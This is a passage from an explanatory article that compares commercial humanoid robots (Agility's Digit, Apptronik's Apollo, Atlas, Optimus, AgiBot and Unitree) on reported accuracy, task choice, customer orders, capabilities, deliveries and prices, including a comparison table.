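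Results from separate trials are a poor substitute for a direct comparison. Agility reports about 98 percent accuracy for Digit and Google DeepMind reports a 96 percent success rate for Apollo, but Digit was moving boxes and Apollo was picking car parts, so the difference doesn't show which robot is better.

The choice of tasks could also reverse a ranking. In Google DeepMind's own tests, Apollo succeeded 92 percent of the time when it unscrewed a light bulb and 36 percent when it screwed one in. A hypothetical rival that succeeded 70 percent of the time at both would lose to Apollo if a contest tested only unscrewing, but would win if it tested only screwing in or averaged the two.

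The logistics company GXO may have the best private evidence, because it has tried robots from several makers. It decided to order more Digits and plan for up to 1,000 Apollos, which shows that it considers both robots promising. Neither plan includes Atlas or Optimus, so we can't tell from them how GXO would rank either robot against Digit or Apollo.

### How do the companies compare on each criterion?

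The table covers the American robots Atlas and Optimus and the two largest Chinese makers by shipments, AgiBot and Unitree. Both Chinese companies sell models of very different sizes, so a single payload figure for either would be misleading. Their delivery figures are estimates based on Counterpoint's market-share figures for the third quarter of 2026.

| Criterion | Boston Dynamics (Atlas) | Tesla (Optimus) | AgiBot | Unitree |
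|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movement | Got up, walked and danced live at CES with a pilot | Walks and guides visitors at Tesla's offices; fell at a teleoperated event | Danced and posed at CES; its factory model has wheels | Boxed, danced and did acrobatics at CES |
| Payload | 50 kg for a moment, 30 kg sustained | 20 kg for the older Gen 2 | Depends on the model | Depends on the model |
| Hands | Three or four fingers, depending on the source, with touch sensors | 22 degrees of freedom in each hand; durability unsolved | Served prepared drinks at CES | CES show included little handling of objects |
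| Autonomy shown in public | Sorted car parts at CES, with engineers ready to take over | Promised video of unprogrammed tasks has not appeared | Copied dance moves at CES; the role of operators was unclear | CES show was largely remote-controlled |
| Units delivered, third quarter of 2026 | Not published | None to outside customers | About 4,600 | About 4,200 |
| Outside customers | Google DeepMind, a research partner; GlobalFoundries starts tests in early 2027 | None; first deliveries expected around the end of 2027 | Theme parks, factories, rental firms and data centres for robot training | Mainly universities, laboratories and entertainment companies |
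| Price | $130,000, as reported | Not on sale; $20,000–30,000 claimed | Not announced at its US launch | $4,900 to $29,900 for the basic humanoids listed earlier, before tax and shipping |
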